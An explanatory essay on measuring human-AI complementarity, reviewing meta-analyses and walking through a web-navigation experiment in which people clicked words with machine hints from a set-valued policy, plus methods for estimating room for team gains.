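# Testing whether machine hints make people better than either people or AI alone

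## What has to be compared, and what past experiments lead one to expect

Computer programs advise people on many decisions that people still make themselves. A radiologist reads a scan with a program's markings beside it, and a shop manager looks at a suggested order before typing in the final one. Researchers usually test this by comparing people who get the program's hints with people who don't. That comparison can show that the hints help, but not whether the person adds anything to what the program would have done alone.

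Suppose people answer 70% of a set of questions correctly on their own and 78% with hints from an AI system, while the AI alone answers 80% correctly. The hints helped, but when people overruled the AI, they lowered accuracy on balance, leaving it two points below the AI's own score. An experimenter who never tested the AI alone would see only the gain from 70% to 78% and report a success.

So the experiment needs three conditions. In *human alone*, people do the task without any hint. In *AI alone*, the automated system does the same task instances with no person involved. The *team* is a person who receives hints from the AI and takes the decisions. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the human alone. *Complementarity*, which some papers call synergy, means that the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone, and its size is

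complementarity effect = team score − max(human-alone score, AI-alone score).

In the example the effect is 78 − 80 = −2 points, even though augmentation is +8. The comparison is reversed for measures where lower is better, such as errors. The definition in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), for example, requires the team's loss to be strictly lower than the smaller of the two solo losses. The idea goes back at least to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which pointed out that earlier studies had shown AI explanations making teams more accurate only in settings where the AI alone beat the best team.

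Augmentation is still the right measure in some settings. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, point out that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. If a doctor has to sign the diagnosis, the AI cannot be used alone at 80%, and the 78% the doctor reaches with AI is better than the 70% the doctor reaches without it. They also note that where rare mistakes do great harm, as in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth keeping a person who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents some of those mistakes. The formula accounts for this only if its score weights errors by the harm they do. Plain accuracy counts a missed tumour the same as a needless second scan.

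### Scores in a task with many steps

Percent correct is a suitable measure of performance on a quiz. For a task made of linked decisions, it is easier to describe performance in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that deals with learning through interaction. One such task is to start on one page of a website and reach a target page by clicking links.

The *state* is the situation the person is in, here the page on the screen. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) uses a formal model in which the state must contain everything that affects what happens next, so the route taken to reach it no longer matters. An *action* is one of the choices available in that state, here a click on one of the page's links. A *reward* is the number the task gives after an action, say 1 for arriving at the target and 0 for any other click.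 A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, here each page to the link to click.

What counts in the end is the sum of rewards over the whole search, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first click and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a person who reaches the target on the third click earns 0.9² = 0.81, and one who needs six clicks earns 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The average return over many searches is the score that goes into the complementarity formula. It is a better measure than the share of clicks that match the AI's choice, because some departures from the AI's route cost nothing and others send the person off into a distant corner of the site.

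In these terms, AI alone is a program that clicks the link its policy prescribes, and a hint shows that link to the person. A hint may also contain several links. Milani Fard and Pineau define a policy that offers a set of acceptable actions in each state and lets the user choose among them, because the user may know something the model leaves out, as a doctor may know how a patient feels about side effects. They call such a policy non-deterministic, but "set-valued" is less confusing. Most people who hope for complementarity rely on some version of their argument.

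### The pooled evidence

The 2024 study by Vaccaro and colleagues is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many separate experiments. They searched three databases for papers from January 2020 to June 2023, found 5,126, and kept 74. They included a paper only if it described an original experiment, reported performance in all three conditions, and gave enough figures to calculate the size of the differences. This rule excludes tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, where teams might look best. The 74 papers contained 106 experiments. Many of these tested several kinds of assistance or used several measures of performance, so the analysis covers 370 effect sizes.

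The preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) puts accuracy, error and quality on one scale using Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction because the raw ratio tends to be too high in small samples. A positive g means the team did better than whatever it is compared with. By the convention cited in the preprint, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores in the opening example had a standard deviation of 10 points, its augmentation would be about +0.8 and its complementarity effect about −0.2.

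The real averages are close to that. In the table, "better party" means the human alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher in the experiment.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against better party | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against better party, human stronger | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
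| Team against better party, AI stronger | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Team against better party, decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Team against better party, creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The formula subtracts the larger of the two solo scores because a team can beat a weak AI without doing better than the people would have done alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared teams with the AI alone and got +0.30, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.03 to 0.62). The figure is that high because teams beat the AI by a very large margin (g = 2.20) in the experiments where people were stronger. The press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), is a little imprecise in summarising the result as teams failing to surpass AI systems on their own, since the clear shortfall was against whichever of the two was better alone.

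Teams tended to beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were the stronger of the two, but to fall well short of the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Augmentation was larger when the AI was stronger (+0.74) than when people were (+0.40). An experimenter who picks an excellent AI and measures only augmentation is therefore likely to report a large gain where complementarity is least likely.

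Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73% were the same across tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the team 69%, a complementarity effect of −4 points. When it was classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the team 90%, an effect of +9 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because the two tasks differ in many ways besides how good people are at them.

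The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, participants pick from a fixed set of options or give a number, as when they classify deepfakes, forecast demand or diagnose a case. In creation tasks, they produce an open-ended response, such as a summary or an image. Teams showed a loss on decision tasks and an apparent gain on creation tasks, and the difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.006). But the estimate for creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes, so the gain could easily be zero. Choosing which link to click is a decision, so the result for decision tasks is the relevant one for web navigation.

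Even so, complementarity is not rare. Among the decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team's average came out above the better party's in 140 of 315 effect sizes (44%). Some of those will be luck, and several often come from one experiment, but the analysts estimate that about 98% of the variation in the complementarity results reflects something other than sampling error. An average of −0.23 over such varied results is a starting expectation and can't settle any particular case. It may also understate what teams could do with practice, since Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went.

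### Whether the pattern holds for newer AI

The experiments in the 2024 analysis used much weaker AI than today's. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems as mostly older than frontier language models and often simple classifiers. Sixty-five of the 370 effect sizes came from "Wizard of Oz" set-ups, where the experimenters simulated the AI. The complementarity figures rose with year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to +0.11 in 2023, although neither of the last two years differed reliably from zero. In 2024 it was reasonable to hope that the problem was going away.

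On the evidence so far, people working with generative AI do better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. In October 2026 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI only, with almost no overlap in studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, teams beat people alone by g = +0.53. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, their effect was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing outlying experiments shrinks this deficit to −0.20 but does not eliminate it. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and humans audited only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors will have got through. A more serious limit is that the negative figure rests on 171 effect sizes, about 9% of the total, because the other experimenters did not report how the AI performed alone. Most of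 these studies therefore don't show whether the people improved on the machine.

Individual experiments with language models have had mixed results. In a diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues review, physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, physicians without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. The complementarity effect was therefore −16 points, though comparing only the two groups of physicians would have suggested a null result. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two likeliest answers to the questions on which it was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. With 122 test questions, the margin over the model is less than one question, and most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions.

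The best recent counterexample is *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which 69 participants played a simulated game in class, repeatedly ordering stock against uncertain demand. On a normalised profit score, people who saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning averaged 0.534, against 0.482 for the automated system alone and 0.466 for people without the model, a complementarity effect of about +0.05. People seem to have contributed by stepping in when the model made mistakes, such as when it failed to detect that a shipment had been lost. The result calls for some caution because the game used only three demand histories, and the people in the comparison group still saw an order suggested by a conventional formula, so they were not strictly "human alone". But the experiment was preregistered, the differences were statistically significant, and the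 task, like web navigation, is a sequence of decisions.

In a new experiment where an AI gives hints and a person decides, it is reasonable to start by expecting the person to do better with the hints than alone, but not better than the AI alone (augmentation without complementarity). Complementarity becomes less likely as the AI improves, because a stronger AI leaves fewer errors for the person to correct.

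The same comparison matters for human oversight of AI, in which people check a system's output for mistakes or harmful behaviour, because a reviewer who makes the AI's decisions worse is a weak safeguard against its errors. Assistance from the AI may weaken this check further. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that on questions the AI got wrong, panels of three raters were right 36.7% of the time unaided but only 20.6% of the time when they saw candidate answers from the AI, although their accuracy over all questions barely changed.

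## A web-navigation experiment with hints, step by step

Milani Fard and Pineau end their 2011 journal paper on set-valued policies with an experiment that compares people alone, AI alone, and people given machine hints. They would have preferred to test doctors choosing treatments, but such studies are expensive and need many medical professionals, so they built a web game that both people and programs can play. People with hints had the highest average score for every target word reported. The experiment is small enough to follow from the rules of the game to the last p-value, which makes it easier to see how far to trust the result.

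### The game

A player gets a target word, such as "marriage", and ten clicks to visit as many Wikipedia pages containing that word as possible. Each such page counts as one hit. The player can click any word on a page, whether or not it is a link. The game then uses Google to search Wikipedia for the clicked word plus a keyword from the current page, and opens one of the top eight results at random.

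If the player is on a page about a medieval king, clicking "queen" would probably lead to pages about royal families, many of which mention a marriage, while clicking "cavalry" would probably lead to pages about battles. Because of the random draw, a sensible click can still land on a useless page. A single game is therefore weak evidence of a player's skill, and only averages over many games are worth comparing.

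The pages came from an edition of Wikipedia for schools, which had 5,502 articles according to Wikipedia's project page *Wikipedia CD Selection*. *Wikispeedia* (West, Pineau and Precup, 2009) describes a similar, earlier game in which players click links to get from one article to another. People usually head for a general article with many links, then narrow the search towards the goal. One player got from Seychelles to Great Lakes through Fishing, North America and Canada. A program with a map of all the links would compute the shortest path, which runs through Asia and American English.

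In a game like that, people may not be able to help a program much. West and Leskovec (2012) report in *Automatic Versus Human Navigation in Information Networks* that simple programs found shorter paths than people on average, even without sophisticated background knowledge. Milani Fard and Pineau wanted a program and a person to score about the same in their game, and designed both the rules and the AI to that end.

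### Building the AI player

The AI needed states, actions, and an estimate of what each action leads to in each state. Treating each of the thousands of pages as a state and every word on them as an action would have created far too many combinations to learn, so Milani Fard and Pineau grouped the pages into fewer states and the words into fewer actions.

They used Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a method that sorts documents into topics according to the words in them. *Secure latent Dirichlet allocation* (2025) explains the variant they chose. A program goes through every word in every document, works out which topic the word most likely belongs to, updates the topics, and repeats until the topics stop changing.

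This produced 20 topics, each with 20 typical keywords. The state is the topic of the current page. Each keyword list corresponds to one action, which is to click a word from that list. On a page about warfare, for example, the AI might click a word from a list about religion.

A program clicked keywords at random and recorded 200,000 moves between pages to measure where each action leads. The 20 states and 20 actions make 400 combinations, so each has about 500 recorded moves on average. For each combination, the records give estimates of how often it leads to a page of each topic and how often the new page contains the target word. A page with the target word is a hit and earns a reward of 1, while any other page earns 0, so the return over ten clicks without discounting is the number of hits. These estimates can be used to compute the policy with the highest expected return. Each target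 word needs its own policy because the rewards depend on the word.

The model is coarse because it treats all pages in a topic alike, whereas a person can read the page and notice that this particular king married six times. But the model uses data from 200,000 moves, and a new player has no experience of how the search behaves. If the team does better than either the person or the model alone, the most likely reason is that the two have different information.

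Milani Fard and Pineau chose the number of states and actions and the settings of the topic model so that the AI's best policy would perform about as well as people. This matters because two players of similar strength have more chances to correct each other. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* later selected questions on which its AI was about as accurate as people, for a similar reason. It argued that when the AI is far more accurate, people are more likely to get wrong everything that the AI gets wrong, so they can't correct any of its mistakes.

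But the designers deliberately matched the AI's skill to people's, so the experiment can't show whether people would still add anything to a stronger AI. Stronger players of related games do exist. Hickey, Knight and Bishop (2026), in *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?*, found that even the now outdated GPT-4o reached its target about as often as people did.

### Offering several actions with a guarantee

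The hints came from a set-valued policy Π, which offers a set of actions Π(s) in each state s. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) prefer "set-valued" to "non-deterministic" because the policy itself is not random and always offers the same set in a given state.

It is not obvious how to score such a policy, since the result depends on what the user picks. Milani Fard and Pineau assume the worst, namely that the user picks the worst action on offer every time:

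Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

V(s) = the smallest Q(s, a) among the actions a in Π(s)

Here R(s, a) is the average immediate reward for taking action a in state s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and γ is the discount factor. So the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, assuming the user chooses badly there too. The standard formula for the best policy is the same, except that it takes the largest Q instead of the smallest.

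A policy is ε-optimal if, in every state,

V(s) ≥ (1 − ε) V*(s),

where V* is the expected return under the best policy. With ε = 0.1, a user who always picks the worst action on offer can still expect at least 90% of the best possible return.

The last click of a game is the simplest case, because nothing comes after it. Suppose three actions have a 50%, 46% and 30% chance of a hit. The best value is 0.50, so with ε = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.45. The policy can offer the first two actions, since even the worse one has a 46% chance. Adding the third would lower the worst case to 30%, which breaks the guarantee.

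This gets harder earlier in the game because small losses add up. *MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies* (Fard and Pineau, 2008), an earlier version of the same work, gives an example with three decisions in a row, almost no discounting and ε = 0.05. At each of the first two decisions, the best action has a reward of 0 and the alternative has a reward of −3. At the third, the best action has a reward of 100 and the alternative 99. The best total is 100, so the worst total has to be at least 95.

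| Alternatives on offer | Worst total | Guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Yes |
| The 99 | 99 | Yes |
| The 99 and one of the −3s | 96 | Yes |
| The 99 and both −3s | 93 | No |

Either −3 action is acceptable, but not both, so what to offer in one state depends on what is offered in the others. Tang and colleagues warn against the shortcut of keeping every action that would come within the margin if the best choices followed it. Each −3 action in the example passes that test, because the total is 97 when the user does everything else right. A policy built this way would offer all three alternatives, and a user could end up with 93.

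Milani Fard and Pineau look for the policy that offers the most actions in total while keeping the guarantee. One of their two methods is a search that starts from a small policy known to be safe, adds one action at a time and recalculates the worst case. If an addition breaks the guarantee, the search stops adding to that policy, since offering more actions can never raise the worst case. Existing methods can calculate the worst case by reversing the sign of all the rewards and finding the best policy that uses only the actions on offer.

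The number of actions on offer can grow quickly with ε. When the researchers applied the search to data from a large trial of depression treatments, the policy offered patients with the mildest symptoms one treatment at ε = 0.01, two at 0.015 and four at 0.02. In the web game they set ε to 0.1, five times the largest of these values. They don't report how many actions the sets contained or how many highlighted words a player saw on a typical page, but there could have been many, since each action had 20 keywords.

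The guarantee is also weaker in the game than in the theory. It covers the choice between keyword lists, but it relies on estimates averaged over random words from each list, so a player who picks the worst word on a good list could do worse than the formula's bound. Players could also ignore the highlighting and click any other word, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

Even where the guarantee of 90% of the AI's best holds, it offers little to a person who already plays as well as the AI. The AI averaged 1.88 hits for "marriage". If that was the best its model could do, the guaranteed minimum was about 1.69 hits, which is less than people got without hints (1.94). The guarantee limits the damage from bad choices, but any gain over the AI has to come from people choosing well.

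### Conditions and results

The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the human-alone condition, they chose their words without help. In the team condition, the game highlighted the words from the set-valued policy. In the AI-alone condition, the program took the action that the best policy prescribed and clicked a random word from that list. It played 1,000 times for each target word.

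| Target word | AI alone: hits | Human alone: hits | Team: hits | p-value, team against human alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

Milani Fard and Pineau also report the number of players and the average time they took:

| Target word | Human alone: players | Human alone: seconds | Team: players | Team: seconds |
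|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 86 | 103 | 86 | 93 |
| Military | 67 | 91 | 97 | 84 |
| Book | 98 | 85 | 83 | 89 |
| Animal | 92 | 96 | 123 | 85 |

The team's average is the highest in every row. The complementarity effect, which is the team's gain over the better of the two solo scores, is +0.69 hits for "marriage", +0.75 for "military", +0.62 for "book" and +0.24 for "animal". People with hints found 36% more pages than people without them for "marriage", 15% more for "military" and 20% more for "book".

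The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large between the two groups of people if the hints had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the gain over the human alone is significant for "marriage" and "book", and barely significant for "military". Players with hints were 7 to 11 seconds faster for three of the words and 4 seconds slower for "book". There are no significance tests for the times, but extra time on the task can't explain the gains for "marriage" and "military".

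For "animal" the gain was small and could easily be chance. Milani Fard and Pineau attribute this to a poor AI, "judging by its low hit rate". But the AI scored more hits for "animal" (2.50) than for "marriage" (1.88), where the hints helped a lot. The number of hits depends heavily on how many pages contain the target word, so a low figure may only mean that the word is rare. "Animal" stands out because the AI was 0.68 hits behind people, while for the other three words the two were within 0.14 of each other.

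Their explanation could still be right in that form, since hints from a worse player should be less useful. But a cautious reader might not put much weight on it, because it rests on one word and came after the results were in.

The figures are also too imprecise to rule out a gain for "animal" as large as the gains for the other words. A smaller gain for "animal" would conflict with the pooled results of Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI teams did best, compared with the better of the two working alone, when people were stronger than the AI.

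### What the design leaves open

The paper concludes that people with hints outperform both people alone and the computer alone, but its only significance tests compare the team with people alone. The tests therefore support augmentation, while the claim of complementarity relies only on comparing averages. That claim probably still holds, since a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the team's lead over the AI was also too large to be luck. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) later tested a similar hint in a firefighting game and found that the team beat both people alone and the AI alone, although their players had to choose from the suggested actions.

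A more serious problem is that the AI's policy chose a list of 20 keywords and then clicked one of them at random. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) includes a short proof that if people choose from a set better than chance, a random pick from that set has a lower value than their choices. People looking for "marriage" can surely do better than chance with a list that contains both "wife" and "century". So part of the team's lead may come from a very basic skill that the AI lacked, and a program that clicked the listed word closest in meaning to the target might have closed much of the gap. The experiment shows that people improved on this particular AI, but it doesn't show that they could improve on every program built from the same data.

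The AI alone also followed a different policy, taking the single best action in each state, while the hints came from the wider set with ε = 0.1. Nobody tested people with hints from only the best action, so it is unclear whether offering several actions helped. Even a single action would have given players up to 20 words to choose from.

The experiment also had no placebo hints, meaning highlighted words that carry no information from the AI. Without them, we can't separate the value of the AI's advice from the effect of highlighting itself, which may have steered players towards words that work well in a search. It would also help to know how often players clicked a highlighted word, but the paper reports only hits and times.

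Milani Fard and Pineau used seven target words but report results for only four, because they could not collect enough data for all seven. This is an ordinary practical problem and need not have biased the results. But they don't give partial results for the other three words or say how much data would have been enough, so readers can't check whether the results for those words went in the same direction.

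The group sizes raise a similar doubt. For "military" there were 67 players without hints and 97 with them, and for "animal" there were 92 and 123. If a coin toss had decided each player's group, splits at least this uneven would occur about 2% and 4% of the time, respectively. The t-test can handle unequal groups, but the paper does not describe how players ended up in each condition or whether the same person could play more than once. If players without hints gave up more often, or if keener players ended up with the hints, the groups would have differed before anyone saw a highlighted word.

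## Choosing a task and an AI that leave room for a gain

When the AI is the stronger party, a team can beat it only by being right on cases that the AI gets wrong. An experimenter can estimate how many such cases there are before the main study by giving people and the AI the same cases separately, without hints, and sorting the cases by who got them right. Suppose a pilot gives this four-cell table:

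| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 60% | 10% |
| Human wrong | 20% | 10% |

The human scores 60 + 10 = 70% and the AI 60 + 20 = 80%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 60 + 10 + 20 = 90%. That is the ceiling for choosing between the two answers, and the room for complementarity is the distance from the better solo score to the ceiling:

room = 90 − 80 = 10 points.

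The room for beating both the human and the AI alone always equals the smaller of two shares, the cases that only the human gets right and the cases that only the AI gets right. Here the smaller share is the 10% of cases that only the human gets right. The 20% that only the AI gets right is the room for augmentation, since always choosing the correct answer when either one has it would raise the human's accuracy from 70% to 90%.

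The room for a gain depends on how much the errors of people and the AI overlap, as well as on their solo scores. With the same scores of 70% for people and 80% for the AI, there is no room if people are right only on cases the AI also gets right, and 20 points if the two are never wrong on the same case. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 30% × 20% = 6% of cases, leaving 14 points. In the example both are wrong in 10% of cases, so their errors overlap somewhat more than they would by chance.

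The ceiling also overstates the possible gain, because it counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a person who tosses a coin will be right on half of the AI's errors. With an AI that is 80% accurate, that puts 10% of cases in the "only the human" cell, the same as in the table, although the coin tosses contain no information. Using questions with many possible answers reduces this problem, as does having several people answer each case. If five out of six people get a case right and the AI gets it wrong, the people probably know something a team could use, whereas an even split on a yes-or-no question may be chance.

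### Where the room comes from

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces the room for a gain to two differences between people and AI. They may have different information, as when a radiologist has spoken to the patient and the program has only the scan. Or they may process the same information differently, so that different cases are hard for each.

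They also point out that a team can sometimes solve a case that neither party solves alone. A radiologist might suspect a malignant tumour when the program detects none, and comparing the evidence might lead to the correct diagnosis of a benign one. In their worked example of 25 cases, the AI gets 13 wrong and the human gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. Perfect selection between their answers would therefore remove 8 of the AI's 13 errors. The hypothetical team uses the human's correct answer in 3 of those 8 cases and solves 3 of the 5 that both got wrong, but gets 2 wrong that the AI had right. It makes 9 errors in total, 4 fewer than the AI alone, which is a complementarity effect of 4 cases. The ceiling from the four-cell table is therefore not a strict limit, but planning a study around gains beyond it is risky.

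Their first experiment tested the effect of people and the AI having different information. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then after seeing the AI's estimate. The AI and all participants had the address, the size, and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half of the 101 participants also saw a photograph, which the AI did not have. For estimates like these, the ceiling is calculated by taking the participant's own guess or the AI's, whichever is closer, for each house.

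| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Room from choosing the closer guess | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Complementarity effect | $2,985 | $15,071 |

The team's lead over the AI was significant only when people could see the photograph of the house. The photograph improved people's own estimates by about $51,000 but the team's by only about $12,000, presumably because the AI's estimate already reflected much of the information in the photograph.

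The second experiment varied how far the AI's skills differed from people's. Participants sorted 15 distorted photographs into categories with the help of one of two AIs, each of which got 4 of the 15 wrong. One was an ordinary image classifier. The other, the complementary AI, had people's answers added to its training data so that it would do better on images that people find hard. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time in both groups. With the ordinary AI, the room for a gain was 6.4 points and the team beat the AI by 1.9 points. With the complementary AI, the room was 24.8 points and the team beat the AI by 12.1 points.

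This is good evidence that the pattern of errors matters even when accuracy stays the same, but weaker evidence for training AIs this way, because the complementary AI made more errors than the ordinary one on the full set of test images (34% against 27%). The researchers chose the 15 images so that the two AIs would tie and fail on different images.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much the judgments of people and image classifiers overlap. They had 145 people and several classifiers label 4,800 distorted images. Nobody saw anyone else's answers, and a statistical model combined them in pairs afterwards. The model also estimated a correlation for each kind of pair. The correlation is high when both members of a pair tend to favour the same labels, right or wrong. It was about 0.7 for two people, 0.65 to 0.75 for two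 classifiers, and only about 0.4 for a person and a classifier.

Their formula shows what this is worth. In the model, a pair's accuracy rises with a quantity r. If we set the noise to 1, the formula for a person and an AI rearranges to

r² = a_M² + (a_H − ρ a_M)² / (1 − ρ²)

where a_H and a_M measure how strongly the human and the machine lean towards the right answer, and ρ is the correlation between them. The first term is what the AI has alone and the second is what the person adds. If both have strength 1, the person adds 1 when the correlation is zero, 0.43 when it is 0.4, and only 0.18 when it is 0.7. If the correlation is 0.4 and the person's strength is only 0.4 of the AI's, the person adds nothing.

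This may help explain why teams do worse, relative to the better party, when the AI is much stronger than the person. Steyvers and colleagues found that a person and a program made the best pair only when their accuracies were fairly close. A lower correlation widens the range of accuracy gaps that works, but the range is limited even at zero correlation. They tested whether the mixed pair beat both two people and two programs, which differs from beating each party alone. This is still a useful extra test because a second AI opinion usually costs less than a person's time. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models similar factors for people who receive an AI's evidence. In its model, whether the result is complementarity, impairment or automation depends on the AI's capability and how much of its evidence the person already has.

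### Why room does not become a gain by itself

Even if the pilot finds plenty of room for a gain, no simple rule for achieving it, such as following whoever is more confident, is safe in general. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this.

Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability, meaning that of all the cases to which a party gives a 70% chance of "yes", 70% turn out to be "yes". A rule takes the two probabilities and returns an answer. The requirement is weak: the rule must never be less accurate than the *worse* of the two parties, whatever the task. The only rules that meet it always follow the same party, except when the other party is completely certain. Any rule that combines the two, such as averaging or following the more confident party, does worse than both on some task.

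An invented set of 115 cases shows how this can happen:

| Cases | Human's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 90% | 90% | 85 | 0 |
| 15 | 90% | 33% | 5 | 10 |
| 15 | 33% | 90% | 5 | 10 |

Both parties are calibrated. The human puts the probability of "yes" at 90% in 100 cases, of which 90 are "yes", and at 33% in the other 15, of which 5 are "yes". The same holds for the AI. Each alone gets 100 cases right. Following the more confident party or averaging the two probabilities means answering "yes" every time, which gets only 95 right. But someone who had seen the table would answer "no" whenever the two disagree, and would get 105 right.

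The theorem shows that complementarity can't be guaranteed just because each party knows how reliable its own judgments are, but it doesn't rule out complementarity in any particular task. That depends on how reliable one party is *given what the other thinks*, and learning this requires both parties' answers to the same cases along with the correct answers. The pilot provides these, which is a good reason to keep its case-by-case results as well as the four percentages.

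The exception for certainty suggests a more modest design, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure is not enough for the guarantee, because the 5% of judgments that are wrong might be exactly the ones where the two disagree.

Even with data on both people and the AI, it can be hard to tell which cases to give to each. Xu and colleagues, who ran the earlier experiment with a model's two most likely answers, also tried combining separate answers from people and an AI. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering general and expert knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and detecting deception. They had GPT-5-mini, a small language model, answer each question 20 times and took its most frequent answer. More than 420 people recruited online together gave three to five answers per question.

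One study dropped a source of 300 questions because the AI scored 98.3% on it, which left at most 1.7 points to gain. On the test questions from the other eight sources, the AI scored 68.9% and the majority vote of the people scored 49.9%. The majority vote was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. These figures imply that both were right on roughly 41% of questions, only the AI on 28%, and neither on 22%. The ceiling for combining them is therefore about 78%, the share of questions that at least one of them got right.

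Xu and colleagues tried several ways of choosing between the two answers. The simplest used the AI's answer unless its confidence score fell below a threshold. Another used the human answer only if the people's confidence was high and the AI's was low. The researchers used 40% of the questions to adjust the confidence scores and set the thresholds, then tested the methods on the rest. The best method reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 percentage points out of a possible 9, or about four questions out of 952. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

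There was room for a gain, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to where it lay. When only the person or only the AI was right, it was the AI about three times out of four, so overruling the AI helps only if the method is quite selective about when to do it. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Confidence was more useful for finding a promising group of questions. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident relative to others from the same source, the AI scored 37.7% and the people's majority answer scored 35.2%. Always picking the correct answer when either had it would have scored 53.3%. This left room for a gain of nearly 16 points over the AI alone, compared with about 9 overall. The best threshold method reached 41.8%, five more questions correct than the AI alone, but this gain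 was not statistically significant either.

Their other method had the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. This raised people's accuracy on some sources, such as questions about long texts, where it rose by 25 points. The method failed completely on the deception questions. The AI turned a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody judged whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

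These results may understate how well experts would do, since the participants were members of the public and some questions require graduate-level science. A stronger model would probably get some of the "only the human" questions right, so the results may also overstate how much people can add to current AI.

A pilot should record anything that might later help identify the cases where people's judgments are worth using, such as the type of case and how sure each party was. Asking people for their confidence takes little effort. Steyvers and colleagues found that combining only the labels from a person and a program gave 63.6% accuracy on their most distorted images. Adding the person's confidence, rated low, medium or high, raised this to 68.6%.

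### Whether web navigation still has room

Before replacing the AI in the 2011 web game with a current language model, an experimenter would need to know whether people can still add anything. Two 2026 studies compared language models with people in the ordinary, link-clicking Wikipedia game, and their results seem to conflict.

Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, gave Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 games that the public had played on a daily puzzle site. All three models reached the target every time, while people did so in 98.5% of games. People also made at least one more unnecessary click on average than any of the models.

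Hickey and colleagues had nine people play 109 games between random articles. No model reached the target significantly more often than these players, and even the best models needed more clicks.

Much of the difference probably comes from the models. Hickey and colleagues tested an older generation, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, while Ziomek and colleagues compared people with three much stronger systems. The games also differed in difficulty, which is the explanation Hickey and colleagues prefer. The daily puzzles were so easy that people hardly ever failed.

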